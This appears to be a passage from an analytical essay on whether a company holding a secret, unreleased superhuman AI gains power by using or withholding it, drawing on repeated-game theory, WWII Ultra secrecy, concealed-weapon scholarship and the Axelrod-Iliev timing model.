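In these games, player 2 sees every move exactly. Aumann and Maschler also studied games in which the players see only signals of what happened. Sorin points out that player 1 can then use a secret without revealing it, as long as the signals look the same as they would have without the secret. One of Renault's examples of a secret is the ability to understand an enemy's communications, which the Allies had in the Second World War.

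### The rules for using Ultra

Ultra was the Allies' name for the intelligence they got by breaking high-grade enemy ciphers, especially those of Enigma, the main German cipher machine. British codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park. In his talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993), Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, put the staff there at about 120 in 1939 and 7,000 by early 1944.

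If the Germans had learned that the Allies were reading their messages, they could have changed their ciphers. The US War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) therefore stated that "momentary tactical advantage is not sufficient ground for taking any risk" of exposing the source. They covered American and British forces in Asia and the Pacific, and set rules such as these:

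- Commanders could not attack a specific land or sea target known from Ultra unless they had also sent out reconnaissance or arranged some other cover.
- Officers could tell pilots only what another source, such as an aerial photograph, might have revealed.
- Orders to units without access to Ultra could never give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation.

The Allies missed some opportunities because of these rules. If a target was about to move and there was no time to arrange cover, a commander was supposed to let it go. American officers who handled Ultra in Europe recalled, in reports from the NSA's records, that commanders at times found the temptation to misuse it almost irresistible.

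The Allies also used planes and bombs to hide that they were reading Axis messages. In March 1945, they learned from a decrypted message that two factories made all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. American bombers destroyed both within hours, and also hit at least two similar targets nearby as cover. In the Mediterranean, the Allies sent planes over supply ships they already knew about from decrypts, so that the planes would appear to have found them. Axis commanders came to suspect that there were about 400 Allied submarines in the area, when there were 25.

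Secrecy also kept information from people on the Allied side who needed it. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a review by the postwar US board for communications intelligence, describes how the British at first disguised decrypts as reports from secret agents. Some officials who didn't know the real source threw them away as worthless. The review also quotes the congressional investigation of Pearl Harbor, which found that officials had guarded decrypted Japanese messages so closely that many policymakers never saw them.

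### The Coventry legend

According to the best-known story of Allied restraint, which is false, Winston Churchill learned from Ultra that German bombers would attack Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940 and let the attack go ahead to protect the source.

*Myth* (McIver 2002), an article in a Churchill society's journal, traces the story to three books from the 1970s. The books disagree about who told Churchill the news and when. In one account he had two days' notice, and in another only a few hours.

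The decrypts did contain a warning of a major raid. On 11 November, the Air Ministry decoded a message that mentioned an operation called "Moonlight Sonata" and four targets. Analysts thought the targets were in the south of England and probably included London. Another message the next day named Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham as targets, but nobody connected it with Moonlight Sonata. On the afternoon of the raid, Churchill was leaving London when he read that the attack was likely that night. He turned back because he expected it to hit London, and waited for the bombers on the Air Ministry roof.

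A Churchill society has an obvious interest in defending him, but other evidence supports its account. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who received the same decrypts as one of the books' authors, recalled going home that evening still wondering where the raid would be. Hinsley (1992) said in a lecture that claims that Ultra had been of any value during the German bombing of British cities in 1940–41 had no substance.

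### What restraint gained

The largest early gains came from avoiding the enemy. From June 1941, Bletchley could read messages to German submarines (U-boats) quickly enough for the navy to send convoys around them. According to Hinsley's lecture, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months before the end of June, and 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. Allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea, Hinsley puts the number of ships saved at about 350.

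A U-boat captain who sees an empty ocean doesn't know that a convoy would have been there if it hadn't changed route. The change can be valuable and still leave outsiders very little to see, like Tarn's decision not to buy the firm with the shortfall in its accounts.

Ultra also had limits. It could not save Crete in May 1941, even though decrypts gave the defenders full details of the German plan. Hinsley thought the Allies would have won the war without Ultra, but later. The British Academy's memoir of him gives his estimate as one or two years later, and on another occasion he said two to four, but any such figure is a guess.

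### What German investigators concluded

The Germans had strong evidence against Enigma's security from the start of the war, as Meyer shows in *Der Fall WICHER*, a once-secret history named after the German inquiry into Polish codebreaking. The Naval Submarine League describes a further inquiry after the British captured a U-boat in 1941. The USCIB review is therefore too generous in stating that no suspicion of the truth reached the enemy in the Atlantic campaign.

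| Date | Evidence | German conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Captured Polish papers included decrypted Enigma messages | One procedure was weak, and changing it would solve the problem |
| 1941 | The British captured the submarine U-570 | Reading Enigma would take long trial and error, with little chance of success |
| August 1943 | An agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading U-boat orders, and Allied forces had just turned up at every U-boat meeting place | Radar or treason was the likely cause |
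| March 1944 | The Allies sank a submarine and a tanker at a meeting place without a convincing cover story | The Allies had probably captured or bought the current keys |

German investigators repeatedly noticed the anomaly but attributed it to the wrong cause. They knew that someone could break Enigma in theory, but thought it would take an impractically large punch-card operation. An Allied prisoner in North Africa told them that the British and Americans had such an operation, but they never followed it up. Senior German cryptographers still believed after the war that Enigma was unbreakable.

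To see how much this belief mattered, suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the enemy has broken a cipher and a 1 in 10 chance that a traitor has sold the keys. The investigator then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the enemy has broken the cipher as it is if a traitor has sold the keys. Treason is still the more likely explanation, by 10 to 1.

The wrong explanation still led to useful precautions. The Germans used more keys, so that a traitor could betray only a small part of their traffic, and Meyer reports that this made the codebreakers' work much harder. After the capture of U-570, the navy also saw a planned new cipher as more urgent. When the cipher came into use in February 1942, Bletchley lost the ability to read the U-boats' messages for about ten months.

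The Allies acted on a secret for years against an enemy who had good reason to suspect it. They were careful, but they also benefited from German overconfidence. A company with a secret AI couldn't count on the same luck, because in late 2026 everyone who follows a leading AI company thinks the chance that it has a model stronger than those it sells is higher than 1 in 1,000.

### Why a company's position is different

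A change of cipher could have made the Allies' decrypts worthless, but a superhuman AI would still work after rivals found out about it. If a company uses its AI to cut costs or design better chips, its position is closer to the game in which player 2 learns the secret but can't act on it. Exposure would do the company very little harm, and it would have less reason to hold back, unless outsiders could respond effectively and in time. Governments could restrict the AI, rivals could speed up their own research, and other traders could refuse to deal.

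Rivals and regulators are not zero-sum opponents either. A rival might gain from licensing the AI, and a regulator might let the company keep its profits if it met certain safety conditions. The company might want investors to know how strong its AI is. Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns also studied such games. Sorin notes their finding that two players who would both gain from cooperating may still fail to do so, because one has private information and the other fears being cheated.

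A company also has many observers, who can share what they learn. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) studies a player who uses the same secret in more than one game. The games above show how costly this can be. Suppose player 1 plays the game that calls for never using the secret against one opponent, and the game that calls for using it fully against another. If the opponents can't see each other's games, player 1 earns 1/4 from the first and 0 from the second. If each opponent sees both games, the two *u* functions cancel out:

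*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) = 0

Player 1 can then earn at most 0 from both games together, however they use the secret. Similarly, a product that is safe to sell on its own may reveal something that ruins a negotiation elsewhere.

Turnover among the observers can help the company. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces player 2 with a series of opponents who each play only briefly. If these opponents see past moves only imperfectly, player 1 can sometimes earn more than Aumann and Maschler's value. Analysts and officials who change jobs every few years may be somewhat like these opponents.

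The time horizon probably matters most. Aumann and Maschler's value is an average over a very long game, so player 1's winnings in the first few months barely affect it. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) showed that player 1 can still guarantee cav *u*(*p*) under many other ways of scoring the game, but what happens in any fixed number of early rounds doesn't affect those scores either. If rivals will catch up within a year, those early rounds are the only ones that matter.

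Suppose the earlier game, in which player 1 should never use the secret, has one round a month, and player 2 takes six months to understand what player 1's moves mean. By using the secret openly, player 1 earns 1/2 a month for those six months and nothing afterwards. Ignoring the secret earns player 1 1/4 a month throughout.

| How long the secret would be useful | Total from open use | Total from ignoring it |
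|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 | 2 |
| 12 months | 3 | 3 |
| 24 months | 3 | 6 |

Using the secret openly is better than restraint if outsiders need more than half of its useful life to understand it. An investor who reads quarterly accounts could easily take that long. A player who knew when the secret would lose its value could do better by saving open use for the last six months, but a company can't know exactly when its rivals will catch up. A company with a short lead may therefore have little reason for the restraint that served the Allies so well. Outsiders would have to notice quickly to limit its gains.

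A company also has to trust its employees. Bletchley's staff and thousands of people who used its work kept it secret from the public until the 1970s, but they had been fighting a war and could be prosecuted for talking. Even so, the Soviet Union had an agent at Bletchley. Anthropic's 5,300 employees can resign, join a rival or talk to a journalist, and insiders have already told Axios about its unreleased models.

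The risk of exposure depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of revealing it convincingly, and they acted independently, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 39% with 5,000 people but only 0.5% with 50. Over six months, the chance with 5,000 people would be about 22%. A company could reduce the risk by telling fewer people, but then fewer people could use the AI.

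## Whether a secret capability gives power while unused

A company that fears exposure could leave its secret AI unused. According to the second half of the original dilemma, the AI would then give it nothing. But the company could still use it later, and might act differently today because it has the AI. Whether this counts as power depends on what "power" means.

### Power as ability and power as influence

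A capability can give power without being used. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but most people would agree that having nuclear weapons has given countries power. A secret AI is a harder case, because other people don't know it exists.

Theorists have long disagreed about whether power is an ability to do something or an influence over what other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) puts the philosophers Thomas Hobbes and Peter Morriss on the side of ability, along with the later work of the sociologist Steven Lukes, who called power "a potentiality that may never be actualized". The political scientist Robert Dahl is on the other side. He held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B otherwise wouldn't. Although the word "can" suggests an ability, Dahl looked at whose preferences won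 in actual decisions when he studied who held power in the city of New Haven.

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical software company, has a secret AI that could write a product good enough to take most of a competitor's customers. Tarn never asks it to, and the competitor never finds out. On Morriss's view, Tarn has power over the competitor anyway, just as a swimmer sitting on the beach still has the ability to swim. Someone using Dahl's method would find no sign of this power, because the competitor has done nothing differently.

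Morriss also distinguishes what people could do in suitable conditions from what they can do in their current ones. If Tarn's AI needs 50,000 chips and Tarn has 500, Tarn has much less power than the AI's test scores suggest.

For the original dilemma, it seems better to define power as ability, because people who worry about abuse care about what the company could do to them. A stranger with a copy of your house key is a problem even before any burglary. But defining power as influence is better for working out what the company gains from the AI today.

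### A deterrent that nobody knows about

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks it with nuclear weapons. It hasn't told anyone yet, so the machine does nothing to stop a rogue American general from attacking. The political scientists Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, used the story to explain a problem with real weapons that work only while they are secret. The owner has three options, and each has a drawback:

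- If the owner says nothing, the weapon deters nobody.
- If the owner describes the weapon but gives no proof, the enemy may not believe it. An American general in the film dismisses the machine as a trick.
- If the owner proves that the weapon works, the enemy can start looking for a defence.

Companies also want to deter rivals. Suppose a rival is thinking of entering Tarn's market. The rival would make $300 million if Tarn had only ordinary AI, but would lose $100 million if Tarn had a superhuman one. If the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that Tarn has a superhuman AI, it expects to make $260 million and enters. It would stay out only if it put the chance above 75%.

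The rival's decision depends on what it believes, so a false rumour of a secret AI could protect Tarn as well as a real one. A leading AI company in late 2026 may already get some such protection, because its rivals know it has unreleased models but not how strong they are.

An unused capability that nobody suspects can still affect other people, because the option of using it can change its owner's decisions. Suppose a buyer offers $400 million for Tarn, which would be worth $300 million without its secret AI. Tarn hasn't used the AI, but its directors think it could make the company worth $700 million, so they refuse, and the buyer doesn't know why.

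Secrecy can also cost Tarn a lot of money, since a buyer who knew about the AI might have offered $1 billion. Secrecy is more dangerous for governments. In *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), a podcast interview from International Security, Austin Long explained that if two countries both hide their best weapons, each may overestimate its chances of winning a war, and deterrence becomes more likely to fail.

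### When it pays to reveal a secret weapon

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argued that in a long peacetime rivalry a country can sometimes gain more politically by revealing a secret weapon than it loses militarily. They thought the choice depended mainly on whether the country had other ways to do the same job and how easily the enemy could respond. Earlier scholars had assumed that countries would nearly always keep such weapons secret.

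| | Enemy can respond quickly | Enemy would respond slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else does the same job | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| Other capabilities do the same job | Depends on the case | Reveal |

Their earlier article gives an example of each clear case. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems, including control of nuclear forces. Nothing else could replace it and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness, so the Americans kept it secret. But when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the US government revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications proving that the Soviets were lying about the incident. The United States had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive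 overhaul of their communications.

Timing also matters. In Long's view, a country in a major war would simply use its secret weapons. In a crisis, revealing one might make the enemy back down, but the enemy could then fix the weakness the weapon exploits and return to the dispute two years later. In peacetime, a country might be able to steer its rival's long-term plans.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, is more optimistic about revealing a weapon during a crisis. In its mathematical model of two rival states, a state has three reasons to do so: to avoid direct military action, to discourage a rival that likes taking risks, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The disagreement is partly about how long the benefit has to last. A country that needs only to get through this month's crisis may not mind if revealing the weapon makes it useless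 in two years.

Green and Long's main evidence comes from American efforts to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States warning of war that it could hardly get in any other way. American officials thought the Soviets could easily make their submarines harder to find, so they kept the tracking secret. Then John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, told the Soviets about it. The Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines close to home, where their forces could protect them. The United States took some time to work out what had happened, and years to recover part of its tracking ability.

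By the 1980s the Americans were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew how the US was finding their existing ones. US naval leaders began to speak openly about tracking Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

The change fits the theory well, but it comes from one rivalry, and Walker's spying ended the first period of secrecy. It is also hard to tell how much the Soviets learned from the openness of the 1980s. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from American statements since 1970 that the submarines were targets. But announcing a plan to hunt submarines doesn't show that you can find them, so the Soviets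 could still have learned something new from the later statements.

In *Article Review 145* (2020), the naval strategist James Holmes criticized the theory on the grounds that countries don't have to choose between concealing and revealing a weapon. They can show what it does and hide how it works. Green and Long had themselves discussed a case like this. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, and apparently fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure.

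Holmes also pointed out that people who never practise with a secret weapon may use it badly. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that includes a reply from Green and Long, discusses the risk that military technology will spread. This risk seems particularly relevant to AI, because a company that proves something is possible also shows its rivals what to work on.

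### Hints and private demonstrations

Unlike these weapons, a secret AI would still work after being exposed, so the company would worry mainly about how others responded. Rivals would need months to build something as good, but a government might restrict the AI much sooner. By Green and Long's reasoning, the company would have more to gain from revealing the AI if both governments and the people it wanted to impress were slow to respond.

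A hint would be easy to drop but would probably change few minds, because AI companies have good reasons to exaggerate. To raise the rival's estimate from 10% to 75%, Tarn would need evidence 27 times as likely if it had the AI as if it didn't, and a mysterious post by an employee would be much weaker evidence than that.

A demonstration could. Tarn might ask the audience to choose a hard problem with an answer they could check, and have the AI solve it while they waited. This is close to what Holmes recommended, since the audience would learn what the AI could do but little about how Tarn built it. A mathematical proof would not make it easier to defend against the AI, but breaking a common cipher would prompt everyone to replace it.

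Tarn could also show the AI to only a few people. If one demonstration persuaded a bank to lend Tarn $1 billion at 5% interest instead of 8%, Tarn would save $30 million a year. The public would see a company with a cheap loan. A demonstration to a government minister could have far more serious results, and outsiders might see only an unexpected change of policy.

Tarn would then have influence in Dahl's sense as well as ability in Morriss's, even if the AI did no work after the demonstration. But Tarn would give up some secrecy to gain that influence, because each person who saw the private demonstration could tell others or begin preparing a response.

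### Working out the value of waiting

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the psychologist Rumen Iliev studied a simpler choice, in which someone with a secret way to exploit a weakness in an enemy's computers can use it now or save it for later. Using it may alert the enemy, who can then fix the weakness. But if the owner waits, the enemy may happen to fix the weakness anyway.

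In each period the owner sees what is at stake and decides whether to act. The value of the secret is

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)[*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)]*wPV*

The terms mean:

- *V* is the value of having the secret, counting every future use.
- *s* is the current stakes, or what the owner would gain by acting now. The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of different stakes in future.
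- *T* is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the owner acts. Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) is the chance that the stakes are at least that high.
- *G*(*T*) is the average gain on the occasions when the owner acts.
- *S* is *stealth*, the chance that the secret can still be used in the next period if the owner uses it now.
- *P* is *persistence*, the chance that it can still be used in the next period if the owner leaves it alone.
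- *w* is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today. If *w* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

The part of the equation before the plus sign covers periods when the owner acts, gains *G*(*T*), and may be able to act again later. The rest covers periods when the owner waits, gains nothing, and keeps the secret with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

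Suppose the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.2. An owner who acts only on a roll of 4 or more acts half the time and gains an average of 5 each time. If *P* is 0.9, the value is 0.5 × 5 / (0.19 + 0.5 × 0.63), or about 4.95. The table compares this with the other thresholds.

| Act on a roll of | Value if *P* = 0.9 | Value if *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4.27 | 4.27 |
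| 2 or more | 4.66 | **4.30** |
| 3 or more | 4.92 | 4.11 |
| 4 or more | **4.95** | 3.65 |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 2.86 |
| 6 only | 3.39 | 1.68 |

The owner does best to ignore half the opportunities when persistence is high, but only rolls of 1 when it is 0.5. An owner who always acts gets the same value in both columns, because persistence affects only owners who sometimes wait.

In the die example, an unused secret can be worth more than the average roll. Suppose persistence is 0.9 and the owner rolls a 3. Acting gives 3 now plus a future worth 0.89, for a total of 3.89. Waiting gives nothing now, but the future is worth 4.01, so the owner leaves the secret unused. An unused AI would give its owner nothing only if the owner were never going to use it.

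Waiting is more attractive when a few opportunities are very valuable. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and persistence is 0.9, the owner should wait for one of the two highest. If the stakes never change, as they might for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, waiting has no benefit, and the owner should act immediately and as often as possible.

### Stuxnet and the rare-earth embargo

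Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The worm relied on four flaws unknown to the software's makers. Any of these might have been discovered and fixed, so Axelrod and Iliev thought the worm's persistence was probably low. Its stealth was good. It sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, hid the changes from the control panel, and went undetected for 17 months.

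The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran's nuclear program would be worth much more before Iran could build a weapon than afterwards. Under the model, prompt use is the best choice when persistence is low, stealth is good and the stakes are high, and the attackers apparently did act promptly. The attack probably delayed the program by about six months.

By contrast, they thought China had acted too soon in 2010, when it controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, materials used in electronics and cars. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exports, and Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Other countries had been happy to rely on cheap Chinese supplies, so China could probably have kept this advantage for years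 and saved it for a more important dispute.

These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it. Nobody measured stealth, persistence or stakes beforehand, and values chosen afterwards can easily make a decision look sensible. Axelrod and Iliev recognized that estimating these numbers for a real case was still an open problem.

The model was also built for cyber conflict. A software flaw may become worthless to an attacker once it is repaired, but exposure would do much less harm to a superhuman AI, so the AI's stealth (*S*) might be nearly as high as its persistence (*P*). Acting is better than waiting whenever the stakes exceed *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, which falls to zero as *S* approaches *P*. If using the AI barely shortens its useful life, its owner has almost no reason to save it.

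### How long a hidden AI would keep its advantage

For a secret AI, persistence is mainly the chance that nobody else has caught up by the next period. The best public evidence comes from researchers who measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed models, whose makers don't release the files.

- On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.
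- The research group Epoch AI found in May that the gap since January had averaged four months on its broad index of capability.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete.
- In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute.

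Some of these figures may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

A secret AI might also keep its lead for longer than a public one, because other developers can't use it and learn from its answers. If it were far beyond anything on sale, that lead would also be larger than usual. But the company's closest rivals are other leading companies, which are usually ahead of open models and may have secret models of their own.

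These delays can be converted into persistence by assuming that rivals are equally likely to catch up in any month. If they take *m* months on average, the chance that they have not caught up after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*m*). The table uses this formula for the die game, with *w* still 0.9 a year. It also assumes, as Axelrod and Iliev did in one of their examples, that each use halves the chance of keeping the secret until the next opportunity.

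| Average time until rivals catch up | Persistence over a year | Best rule with one opportunity a year | Persistence over a month | Best rule with one opportunity a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.05 | Always act | 0.78 | Act on 3 or more |
| 7 months | 0.18 | Always act | 0.87 | Act on 4 or more |
| 10 months | 0.30 | Always act | 0.90 | Act on 4 or more |
| 24 months | 0.61 | Act on 2 or more | 0.96 | Act on 5 or more |

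If good opportunities come once a year, a company with a lead of less than a year should take the first one, however small. If they come every month, it can be selective for a short time. With an average lead of seven months, the chance that the AI is still ahead after a year is 18%.

Real rivals are probably more predictable than those assumed in the table. If a company knew its rivals would catch up in about seven months, it could safely wait a few months and then use the AI before losing its lead.

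Competition also affects how soon owners use their secrets. Axelrod and Iliev argued that when more people search for software flaws, someone else is more likely to find each flaw, so its owner should use it sooner. More competition between AI companies would similarly give a company more reason to use a strong model quickly instead of keeping it unused, so competition would not make the model less dangerous.

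### What it costs to leave an AI unused

Storing an AI is cheap because the model is a set of files, and the company has already spent the money to train it. The main cost of leaving it unused is the income the company gives up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in August at more than $65 billion a year. If a company of that size could raise its sales by 10% by releasing a better model, each month of delay would cost it about $540 million in revenue.

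Even a small loss from waiting can make waiting a mistake. In the die game with persistence of 0.9, acting on a 4 or more is only slightly better than acting on a 3 or more. If the owner lost 0.08 for each year of waiting, about 2% of an average roll, acting on a 3 or more would become the better rule.

The company may also lose employees who know how it built the AI. If there are 20 of them, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, there is an 88% chance that at least one will leave that year. Researchers may also be more likely to leave if their best work goes unused. Even if those who leave keep the secret, they can build something similar much faster than someone starting from nothing.

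An unused model produces no results that could attract attention, but thieves could still steal its files without anyone knowing. The owner might then keep saving an advantage it no longer had, much as the US Navy relied on its submarine tracking after Walker had told the Soviets about it.

An unused AI also loses its advantage over time. At the current pace of AI progress, a model kept in storage for a year may be no better than one anybody can download. The company could prevent this by continuing to improve the model, but if the AI did some of that research itself, it would no longer be unused.

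The company may also overestimate what its AI can do. Holmes's point about practice applies here, because high test scores don't guarantee that an AI will cope with a real negotiation or cyberattack. The company's staff would have little experience checking the AI's work or noticing its mistakes. Private exercises would help, but the AI would then be in slight use and more people would know about it.

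### What the owner still gains

A company that tests the AI and never runs it again has still learned what is possible. Tarn's directors might decide not to sign a ten-year lease on offices for 500 accountants because they know an AI can do most of the work. They might also buy computer chips before prices rise, and outsiders would see only ordinary business decisions.

The company could also prepare for when others have an equally strong AI. If tests showed that the model could break into the company's own systems, engineers could repair the weaknesses before a rival's model found them. This is technically a use of the AI, but outsiders would notice almost nothing. The repairs would also stay useful after rivals caught up, unlike most other benefits of a secret lead.

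Readiness for a crisis may be worth more than either. A company threatened by a takeover, a price war or a rival's surprise release could respond with a model it had already built and tested, while a company without one might need months to train one. In a national emergency such as a severe cyberattack, a government might accept terms it would have refused a week earlier if only one company could stop the attack.

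How quickly the company could respond would depend on its computing power. A small company might have to rent thousands of chips at short notice, which would be slow and hard to hide. A leading AI company could switch chips from serving paying customers to running the secret model at scale within days.
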